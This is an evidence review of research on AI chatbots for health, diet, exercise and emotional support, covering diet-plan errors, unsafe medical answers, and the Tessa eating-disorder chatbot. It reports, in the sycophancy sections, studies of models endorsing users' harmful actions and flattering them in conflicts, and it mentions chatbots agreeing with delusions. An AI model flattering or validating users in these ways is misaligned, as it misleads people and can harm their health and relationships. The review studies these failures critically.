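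Participants rated the human coach's messages slightly higher than the AI ones, a statistically significant difference (d = 0.15), although the abstract says the AI messages "matched" the human ones. More importantly, participants were rating advice about someone else's week while imagining it was their own, and the researchers did not test whether the messages affected anyone's weight. According to the paper, automated messages typically lead to a weight loss of only 1% to 2% when they are not part of a fuller programme. Most of those messages were generic and written in advance, so an LLM might do better.

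### Chatbots for losing weight

Wen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Health Chatbot and Plate Recognition*, measured weight in 80 participants who were overweight or obese. All of them used an AI tool that estimated calories from photos of their meals, and one group could also use a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on the messaging app LINE. That group's BMI fell by 1.32 points more than the other group's, a difference of nearly 4 kg for someone 1.7 metres tall.

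That result is hard to reconcile with another statement in the abstract, that the chatbot alone had no significant effect on the main outcomes, since the chatbot is the only difference described between the groups. The researchers also did not assign people at random, so those with the chatbot may have been keener to lose weight. They call for larger randomised trials with longer follow-up.

Systematic reviews have found few better studies. Ekwunife and colleagues found 11 studies of AI programmes to prevent diabetes, and only one, the Sweetch trial, was randomised. Two of the 11 tested conversational chatbots, both in small studies of teenagers. These studies looked at whether the teenagers would use the chatbot and find it helpful, but did not measure weight or blood sugar.

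A broader review by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, covers 38 studies of LLM chatbots for diabetes, obesity and heart disease. Half of the studies were technical evaluations, such as tests on simulated conversations. People who tried the chatbots generally found them easy to use and helpful, but few studies measured behaviour or health, and most of those that did were short or very small.

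### An exercise coach that changed attitudes

One of the best-designed tests of an LLM exercise coach comes from Stanford University. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) built an iPhone app with a coach called Beebo, which ran on GPT-4o. Beebo asked about people's goals, past attempts and obstacles, then worked out a weekly exercise plan with them. It remembered earlier conversations, checked in each week and changed the plan if, say, it rained or the user was tired.

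In May and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 54 adults, most of whom were not very active, to use either Bloom or a version without an LLM for four weeks. The version without an LLM still had weekly plans, reminders, activity tracking and a picture of a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people completed their plans. Participants wore Apple Watches, which had also recorded their activity for three months before the study.

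Both groups became more active, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled. People with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it, but they were no more active. In interviews, both groups mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track. James Landay, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* that these features made it hard for the LLM to do better than the app without it.

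The trial had no group without an app, so some of the shared improvement may have come from being in a study or from better weather in May and June. Jörke and colleagues also say they would have needed hundreds of people to detect a small advantage for the LLM. They cite evidence that older, rule-based coaching chatbots can increase physical activity, so conversation may help people who have no other support. The trial suggests only that conversation adds little in the first month to an app that already does the basics well.

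The groups did differ in how they felt about exercise. People with Beebo came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoyed it more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Some realised that gardening or moving around the kitchen also counts as activity. These changes could matter for well-being even if people's step counts stayed the same, because exercise is more pleasant without guilt.

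The researchers did not test whether the changes in attitude were statistically significant, because they had asked many questions without firm predictions. After a month of hearing from a friendly coach that small efforts count, participants may also have simply repeated that message in the final survey.

Jörke and colleagues suggest that better attitudes might help people stay active in the long run. This is plausible, and in the trial of the goal-setting chatbot Vici, students did better than the control group only after three months. But a four-week trial is too short to tell. A longer one could test the idea fairly easily, because people's watches would keep recording how much they moved.

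## How often is chatbots' health and diet advice wrong?

In late 2024, four popular chatbots answered everyday medical questions, and doctors judged 5% to 14% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Diet plans that chatbots wrote for overweight teenagers had almost 700 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's. Accurate answers don't guarantee good decisions. In a British experiment, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario chose the right course of action no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way, even though the chatbots alone could name a relevant illness almost every time.

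### Diet plans for four invented teenagers

The researchers who added an LLM to a diet chatbot left out meal suggestions because AI meal plans can contain errors. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) tested how large such errors can be. They invented four 15-year-olds: an overweight boy and girl, and an obese boy and girl. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity to write each teenager a three-day weight-loss plan. The prompts, in Turkish, gave no calorie target, since a teenager probably wouldn't know one. This produced 60 daily menus (4 teenagers × 5 chatbots × 3 days), though the abstract describes them as 60 three-day plans.

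A dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a one-day menu for each teenager. The chatbots' menus contained 695 fewer calories on average, roughly a full meal. Judging from the paper's figures, the dietitian's menus averaged about 2,200 calories and the chatbots' about 1,500. Most of the chatbots' menus fell between about 80 calories above the dietitian's and 1,470 below.

The chatbots' menus also had 115 grams less carbohydrate, 20 grams less protein and 16 grams less fat than the dietitian's. At 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat, these differences total about 680 calories, close to the reported gap. The press release, Scimex's *Teens using AI for meal plans*, says the chatbots recommended 20 grams more protein than the dietitian, but the paper's table shows 20 grams less. Protein made up a larger share of the chatbots' menus only because the menus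 were much smaller.

Teenagers are still growing, so Bilen and colleagues worry that a long shortfall could affect their growth, bones and cognitive development. Very restrictive eating at this age also raises the risk of an eating disorder. The guidelines the dietitian followed therefore recommend that overweight teenagers hold their weight steady or gain it more slowly, rather than lose it. The dietitian cut no calories for the two overweight teenagers and about 500 a day for the two obese ones.

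This probably explains part of the gap, because the prompts asked for weight-loss diets and the chatbots provided them. A 1,500-calorie diet would be fairly ordinary for an adult. The chatbots' main mistake may have been accepting the request at all. A good dietitian would first ask whether a slightly overweight 15-year-old should be dieting.

The study used only one dietitian, so it shows that the chatbots' menus had far fewer calories than one plan based on guidelines, but not how much dietitians differ. Another dietitian might have assumed that the teenagers exercised less and set a lower calorie target. This dietitian's menus also weren't a perfect standard, since they got 36% to 37% of their calories from fat, slightly above the guideline limit of 35%. Plans from several dietitians for the same teenagers would show whether the chatbots fell outside the normal range of disagreement. A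 gap of 700 calories probably would, though its exact size is less certain than its direction.

Nobody ate these menus, either. In *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice*, Burton quotes public health researcher Rebecca Raeside, who points out that teenagers didn't write the prompts and often check a chatbot's suggestions against other sources.

Chatbots seem to do better when the user supplies the calorie target than when they have to decide how much someone should eat, which is where they went wrong for the teenagers. *Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans* (Kaya Kaçar, Kaçar and Avery, 2025) tested 30 daily plans from Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT 4.0 for 35-year-olds, with targets from 1,400 to 1,800 calories. Fourteen of the 30 plans came within 10% of the target. None of ChatGPT's ten plans missed it by 20% or more, but half of Gemini's did. The plans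 averaged 72 out of 100 on an index of diet quality, with almost full marks for variety but only 0.27 out of 10 for the balance of carbohydrate, protein and types of fat. So an adult who already knows how much to eat could get a varied, if unbalanced, menu from some of these chatbots.

### Doctors' ratings of 888 answers

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four public chatbots on 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" Each chatbot received every question between September and December 2024, with no further instructions. Fifteen physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a specialist would write, and unsafe if any part of it could harm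 a patient who acted on it.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

The paper's text doesn't give Gemini's rate of unsafe answers, but its significance tests imply 7.7%. Claude gave significantly fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and Llama. The other differences in safety could be due to chance.

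The most common fault was answering immediately when a doctor would have asked a question first. Several chatbots recommended water for babies, which can kill a young infant. GPT-4o suggested ways to relieve sciatica in pregnancy without mentioning that the back pain could be early labour. Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University found a similar problem in 11,000 real health conversations, where answers could be technically correct but unsafe because they missed the patient's circumstances, according to Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026).

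The percentages are less reliable than they look because only one physician rated each answer, and another might have rated it differently. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, three physicians each rated the same 100 ChatGPT answers. At least one physician flagged 16 answers as potentially harmful, but only one answer was flagged by more than one of them. The rate of potentially harmful answers was therefore 16% if one objection is enough, or 1% if a majority is needed.

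Draelos and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with. They expect doctors to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, since doctors can examine patients and read their records. That is plausible for a doctor who knows the patient, but human experts can also do badly when they answer in general terms. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a paper on weight-loss surgery, raters judged 17.3% of experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots'. They considered 9.8% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with 2.7% of the chatbots'.

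Many people who ask a chatbot for health advice wouldn't otherwise ask a doctor. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, experts rated four LLMs' answers about kidney disease as more accurate and safer than the answers on a patient forum. The models scored lowest on nutrition and diet.

Other tests found very different rates. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that 20% of answers from five chatbots were highly problematic, and that nutrition was among their worst subjects. But the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on a test of 150 questions about breathing problems, in which the much newer ChatGPT-5.5 made a major safety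 error in 3.3% of its answers and Grok 4.1 in 10.0%.

Even the form of the question affects how often chatbots are wrong. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five recent models correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care 63.6% of the time when they had to answer in a rigid format, and 70.1% of the time when the question was worded naturally. An error rate therefore describes a particular model, set of questions and standard of judgment, and no single figure should be quoted for chatbots in general.

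### How information gets lost in the conversation

A chatbot can only help if the user describes the problem well and understands the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested this with 1,298 British adults in autumn 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a very severe headache at the cinema. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the illnesses they had considered.

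The researchers randomly assigned people to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant illness when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
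| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants themselves did much worse. No chatbot group named a relevant illness in more than 34.5% of its final answers. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, so a little under half of its answers did.

Participants left important details out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent answers to similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in almost the same words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

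At least as much was lost after the model replied. With GPT-4o, about two thirds of conversations mentioned a relevant illness, but barely a third of participants' final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 illnesses per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the illnesses participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestion.

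The chatbots made no significant difference to how well people decided what to do. About 43% of all answers were right, with or without a chatbot, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models were also less accurate at this task on their own, averaging 56.3% correct, so better communication alone would not have eliminated the errors.

The participants were paid a small amount to act out a scenario. A person with a real headache knows how it feels and has a much stronger reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened or ill to describe it clearly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that testing a model alone exaggerates its usefulness than of how large the exaggeration is for real patients.

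Chatbots can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before suggesting diagnoses. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average, judging by whether their top five suggestions included the diagnosis the person had received from a clinician. The study did not measure what users understood or did afterwards, so it does not show whether a better interview also helps people pick the right diagnosis from the list.

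### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Advice that suits one person can be dangerous for another, as the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States discovered in 2023. Researchers had designed its chatbot, Tessa, to help prevent eating disorders. Morris (2023) reports in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that the association took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its helpline staff.

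Users had found Tessa giving weight-loss tips. It advised one user to eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned, according to Dataconomy (2023). Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reports that Tessa also suggested weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, though it warned against rapid weight loss. The dietitian in the Turkish study prescribed a 500-calorie cut for obese teenagers, but the same advice could contribute to a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia.

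The association's chief executive said in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* that the company running Tessa was not supposed to allow generated replies. But Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) attributes the weight-loss advice to AI features that were added later. The association could cite a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women, but that trial tested a script and provides little evidence about replies outside it.

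### From a wrong answer to actual harm

The harm from wrong answers depends on how common and serious the errors are, whether users notice them, and whether users act on the answers. Draelos and colleagues calculate that if 43 million Americans ask a chatbot a medical question each month, and even 5% of the answers are unsafe, chatbots give more than 2 million unsafe answers a month. The figure is for answers, not injuries, and it assumes that people's real questions are as risky as those in the study.

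Most unsafe answers are not life-threatening. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which covers nerve pain caused by diabetes, reviewers judged 28 of 300 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. They classed 10 of these as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as major, so 2% of all answers had a major problem. But if every question carried an independent 2% risk, someone who asked one a week would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer with a major problem within a year.

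Users can't be relied on to notice bad advice. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients rated the potentially harmful answers just as useful and empathetic as the others, while physicians rated them clearly less useful and less correct. False reassurance is especially hard to spot. Someone told that a change in bowel habits probably comes from stress or travel has no reason to suspect that the answer should have mentioned cancer.

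Many people also act on what they read. In the British advice trial, about three quarters of those who discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had done so. As an example with **invented numbers**, suppose 10,000 people each ask one question and 200 get an answer with a major error. If 180 of them don't notice and two thirds of those follow the advice, 120 people act on it. If the advice is dangerous only in particular circumstances, such as when a baby is under six months old, and those apply to one in ten of the people who act on it, then 12 people are at real risk.

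This also helps explain why the doctors in the study by Draelos and colleagues rated a far higher share of answers unsafe than the 0.09% judged potentially harmful in the British trial. People in the trial had time to explain their situation, while the doctors rated single answers to questions without context and had to consider everyone who might have asked them.

Errors can also deprive people of a benefit without injuring them. A teenager who gets a 1,500-calorie plan may be hungry, give up after three days and conclude that she can't control her weight, when a plan with more calories might have worked. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, many people had a correct suggestion on their screen and did not use it.

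## Do chatbots agree too much and adapt too little to help people change?

There is good evidence that chatbots take the user's side more often than other people do, and that they are better at showing empathy than at adapting a technique to the person. It is much less clear that either limitation explains why chatbots often fail to improve well-being. In a three-week trial, people who talked to a flattering chatbot felt about as good overall as people who talked to a neutral or challenging one, though they were slightly less satisfied than the neutral group with their contact with other people.

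### Why help sometimes means disagreeing

Suppose a man tells his therapist that his colleagues must dislike him, since nobody asked him to lunch. If the therapist only sympathises, the man will probably leave more convinced that they do. A CBT therapist would take his hurt seriously but also ask why else he might not have been invited, and might suggest that he invite someone himself and see what happens. *TherapyGym* (2026) defines this skill, called guided discovery, as exploring problems and helping patients draw their own conclusions.

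In *The Digital Mirror*, Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) use the term "calibrated mismatches" for moments when a therapist departs from the client's view just enough for the client to see that view as one among several. They argue that a therapist who only mirrors the client risks reinforcing the patterns that brought the client to therapy. Coaches face a similar choice when a client explains, for the third week in a row, why they had no time to apply for jobs.

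Training can push LLMs in the opposite direction. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, then adjust the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. If people even slightly prefer replies that take their side, many thousands of these choices can teach a model to agree with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, think this has probably already happened. Their experiments show that people have this preference, but did not test whether training a model on it makes the model agree more.

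### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used another LLM to judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

- **General advice (3,027 questions).** Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
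- **Conflicts (2,000 posts).** These came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers had lost the vote. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- **Harmful actions (6,560 statements).** These included lying about when a document was sent and copying a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47%.

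AI is widely reported to endorse users 49% more often than humans do, but the reported gaps seem to be in percentage points. If so, the models would endorse users about 87% of the time on general advice, more than twice the human rate.

But the percentages for general advice and harmful actions count only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave such answers to about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The models therefore explicitly endorsed nearly half of the harmful statements they judged, but roughly one in ten of all the harmful statements. That is still worrying, and an answer that helps with a plan without commenting on it can also feel like approval. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the findings held when the researchers counted implicit endorsement too.

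The comparison on Reddit posts has a different weakness. The researchers selected only posts that humans had condemned, so humans were bound to score 0% for excusing the people who wrote them. Models excused about half of these people, but that doesn't show how often the models would side with someone in an ordinary quarrel.

### What flattery does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether siding with people changes what they intend to do. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and half got one that disapproved.

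Afterwards, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the flattered and criticised groups.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
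| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. Judging from the reported percentages, average willingness to make amends was about 4.9 in the criticised group and 4.4 in the flattered group. Both are above the middle of the scale, so the typical flattered person still leaned towards making amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the criticised group.

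People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and in the live chats were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

These results are hard to interpret, mainly because the researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral comparison. The gap could exist because flattery made people more stubborn, criticism made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot would have misled them.

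### Later experiments

The same researchers and others have since tested whether a warning label protects people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The banner above the chat had four versions: one gave no warning, one said that the chatbot was an AI, one warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one added to that warning that such agreement can damage relationships and well-being.

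The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = −0.16 to −0.18) but did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Small benefits remain possible, since the warning about agreement could have lowered people's belief that they were right by up to 0.19 standard deviations. Every group got the flattering model, so the experiment adds no evidence on whether flattery itself has an effect.

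Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed anything that validated the user. With this comparison, the effects of flattery look smaller. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that some of the original effect may have come from the criticism.

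The team's three-week trial bears more directly on well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the trial had a good chance of detecting the effects of flattery.

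| Outcome over three weeks | Flattering compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social contact (7-point scale) | 5.51 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20 lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | No significant difference |
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Weaker (d = 0.19) |

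The fall in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They suggest that friends seem like harder work because a chatbot understands people with so little effort on their part. A separate experiment with 592 people fits this idea. After one conversation with the flattering chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18).

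Emotional well-being did not differ between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. If excessive agreement were the main thing preventing chatbots from making people feel better, people using the neutral and challenging versions should have felt better than those using the flattering one. Three weeks may be too short to show a difference, because the harm from a chatbot that never questions someone's marriage or drinking could take years to appear. The harm can come much sooner in extreme cases, where a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions.

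### Scoring a chatbot like a therapist

A chatbot can avoid flattery and still be a poor therapist. Arthur Herbener of Aarhus University and his colleagues tested this in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that 65 university students with problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations each had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on an LLM hosted on site, which Dolan does not name. A second model tracked the time and signalled when the first should move from getting acquainted to analysing the problem, trying a technique and closing the session.

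Trained graduate students read the transcripts and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which trainers and researchers use to assess human therapists. It has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66, and the usual pass mark is 40. The items cover general skills, such as warmth and collaboration, and skills specific to CBT, such as guided discovery, choosing a suitable strategy and setting homework.

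The chatbot reached the passing score of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies that used the same scale. The difference was significant but fairly small (d = −0.30), and the average human only just passed. The chatbot was not significantly worse than the therapists in the six highest-quality human studies (d = −0.08), and it was clearly better than those in five medium-quality studies (d = 0.52). Its overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining studies, which are the least reliable.

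The average also hides that the chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, such as empathy and validation, but worse on the specific skills of CBT. It had trouble identifying the beliefs behind a problem, guiding people to their own conclusions and adapting its techniques to each person. As a hypothetical example, a student who fears that her mind will go blank might test that belief by practising a talk in front of two friends, while a perfectionist might test hers by handing in an essay after one draft instead of five. A breathing exercise might comfort both students, but it wouldn't test their beliefs.

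The comparison with humans is indirect. The therapists in the earlier studies had different clients. Raters in those studies usually worked from recordings, while Herbener's worked from text and knew they were judging an AI. He also stresses that the skill raters can observe is not the same as clinical effectiveness, which the study did not measure.

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a related fault in a GPT-4o chatbot that helps people plan rewarding activities. In sessions with simulated users, the chatbot followed the treatment's steps well but often accepted a plan without checking whether it suited the person. Agreeing too much and adapting too little can therefore be the same mistake. If a man with no energy plans to run 10 km every day, a therapist who asks whether that is realistic is both disagreeing with him and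 tailoring the treatment.

Other studies reach different conclusions about chatbots' skills. In Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), a psychiatrist experienced in CBT consistently scored better than ChatGPT. Results differ even on empathy, as *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) found that LLMs had limited ability to convey it, though that study relied on automated scores.

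The most favourable result comes from Limbic, the company behind the Limbic Care app. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, added clinical-reasoning software to four ordinary LLMs. They had 227 people talk to an ordinary model, an enhanced one or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing which was which. The enhanced models scored 43% higher than the ordinary ones, and higher than the therapists. This suggests that developers can fix weak technique.

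It is less certain that fixing this helps patients. Among users of the company's app, 52% of those with the most exposure to the added software recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the software is most active when people work through structured sessions, and those people may have been more likely to recover anyway. In the randomised trial by McFadyen and colleagues, the company's app reduced symptoms no more than a workbook, which cannot adapt to its user.

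### Memory, follow-up and questions

A therapist usually begins a session by asking how last week's plan went. An LLM can do this only if the software around it saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the new one. Many products now do this, but users still notice when a chatbot doesn't seem to know them. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression try an early version of a chatbot for two weeks. Participants found it easy to use and validating, but complained that its replies were repetitive and impersonal.

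Their depression and anxiety scores fell anyway (g = −0.32 for both), but there was no comparison group, so the drop is little evidence of whether a more personal chatbot would have helped more.

Trials provide little evidence that chatbots would help people more if they had better memory. Personalisation had only small effects in the British advice trial. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the chatbots forgot everything after each conversation, yet people who used the flattering and neutral versions felt slightly more understood over the three weeks. The companion chatbots Jessie and Sam remembered earlier conversations, but neither produced a lasting fall in loneliness. Memory could even make flattery worse. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models become more sycophantic when they have more information about the user.

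The case for following up on plans is stronger. Rollwage and his colleagues call poor engagement with exercises between sessions a key reason why CBT fails, and the experiments on monitoring progress that Schimpf and colleagues cite also support following up. Check-ins might also sustain users' sense of accountability, which soon faded with the career coach Leon. But weekly check-ins from the exercise coach Beebo did not make people more active than ordinary reminders did, so the prompt may matter more than the conversation around it.

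Chatbots also tend to give advice before they have asked enough questions. In medicine, the versions of Google's SymptomAI that asked more questions first were more accurate. For personal problems, the only evidence is from the skill ratings, where guided discovery was one of the chatbot's weak points. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues propose that models ask people questions about a conflict before giving an opinion, which might also reduce flattery, but they have not tested this.

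Questions also have a drawback, because some people want a quick answer. Carebot is a chatbot for young people who look after a sick relative or friend. Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, designed it to ask users whether they want advice immediately or after one or two questions. They did not compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether the questions lead to more useful advice.

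### Does it matter that people stop?

Use of self-help programmes usually falls quickly. Garg and colleagues cite a review of digital tools for young carers that found people stuck with self-guided tools much less than with structured programmes. High retention in pilot studies can be misleading. In the study by Graupensperger and colleagues, 95% of participants stayed for the full two weeks, but they earned $50 for each week in which they used the chatbot for an hour.

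Most of Mindsurf's benefit in the Mexican trial lasted after people stopped using it, and the extra time that people spent with Limbic Care brought no extra relief. Some people stop because they have learned what they needed, which is also how good therapy ends. Cavalera and colleagues note that human therapists aim to make clients less dependent on them over time.

Use probably matters most at the beginning. The managers in the trial by de Haan and colleagues who never opened their coaching chatbot got nothing from its advice. The minimum amount of use a person needs must fall somewhere between never starting and stopping after a useful month, but the trials haven't established where.

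### The case for warmth

A chatbot that constantly challenged people would have its own problems. People confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect judgment, and someone who feels criticised early on may never mention what is really troubling them. In a study of 391 people by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, the flattering version of a chatbot provided considerably more emotional support than the neutral one (d = 0.54), and its advice seemed equally informative. In their three-week trial, people also felt better after talking to the flattering version and were more inclined to follow its suggestions. That could help someone who needs encouragement to see a doctor.

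Garg and colleagues found that a chatbot can easily become too practical. They trained Carebot, which is based on Google's Gemma 3 27B, on 10,000 invented conversations about caregiving. Well-being experts preferred it to the original model, and an LLM judge chose it 85% of the time. But when 90 young carers each tried one of the two models, those with Carebot more often found the replies too practical and brief, with too little emotional support.

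When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, however, dropout did not differ significantly between the three styles, and about 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations. But they received a bonus for finishing, and unpaid users might be quicker to leave a chatbot that challenges them.

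A chatbot can be warm without agreeing. In one of the experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the verdict of the reply. The verdict had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly tone had no significant effect on either. So a chatbot could tell the woman that it makes sense to feel hurt, and then ask how her sister would describe the same evening.

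It may be hard to make a chatbot warm without also making it sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues steered Llama towards warmth, its score on a test of sycophancy also rose, although they had not intended that. Developers will probably have to train for warmth and against sycophancy, and measure the two separately.

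## Who is left worse off by using a chatbot for support?

Chatbots have probably left some people worse off, most likely those who already had delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts, but nobody knows how many. Researchers have good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond badly to people in crisis. They have much less evidence about what happens to those people afterwards, because most trials are too small to detect rare harms and may leave out the people at greatest risk.

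### How an average can hide harm

Suppose a chatbot lowers depression scores by 5 points in 10% of users, raises them by 5 points in another 10%, and leaves the rest unchanged (these numbers are invented). The average effect is zero, so a trial that compares only averages would show no difference.

Trials can look for harm by comparing how many people in each group clearly got worse. In the British advice trial, these rates were very similar whether people discussed a problem or a hobby. But a trial needs many participants to detect a modest difference. If 5% of the control group and 8% of the chatbot group get worse, it needs about 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

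Even if people get worse at equal rates with and without the chatbot, it could be making some people worse while preventing just as many others from getting worse. The spread of scores can offer another clue. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 5 points without the chatbot, it should rise to about 5.5 with it, because the chatbot raises some people's scores and lowers others'. Researchers can also decide in advance to compare the effect in different kinds of people, such as those with and without a history of psychosis (losing touch with reality, for instance through delusions or hallucinations).

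Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* that the Therabot trial screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial can't show how those people would have fared.

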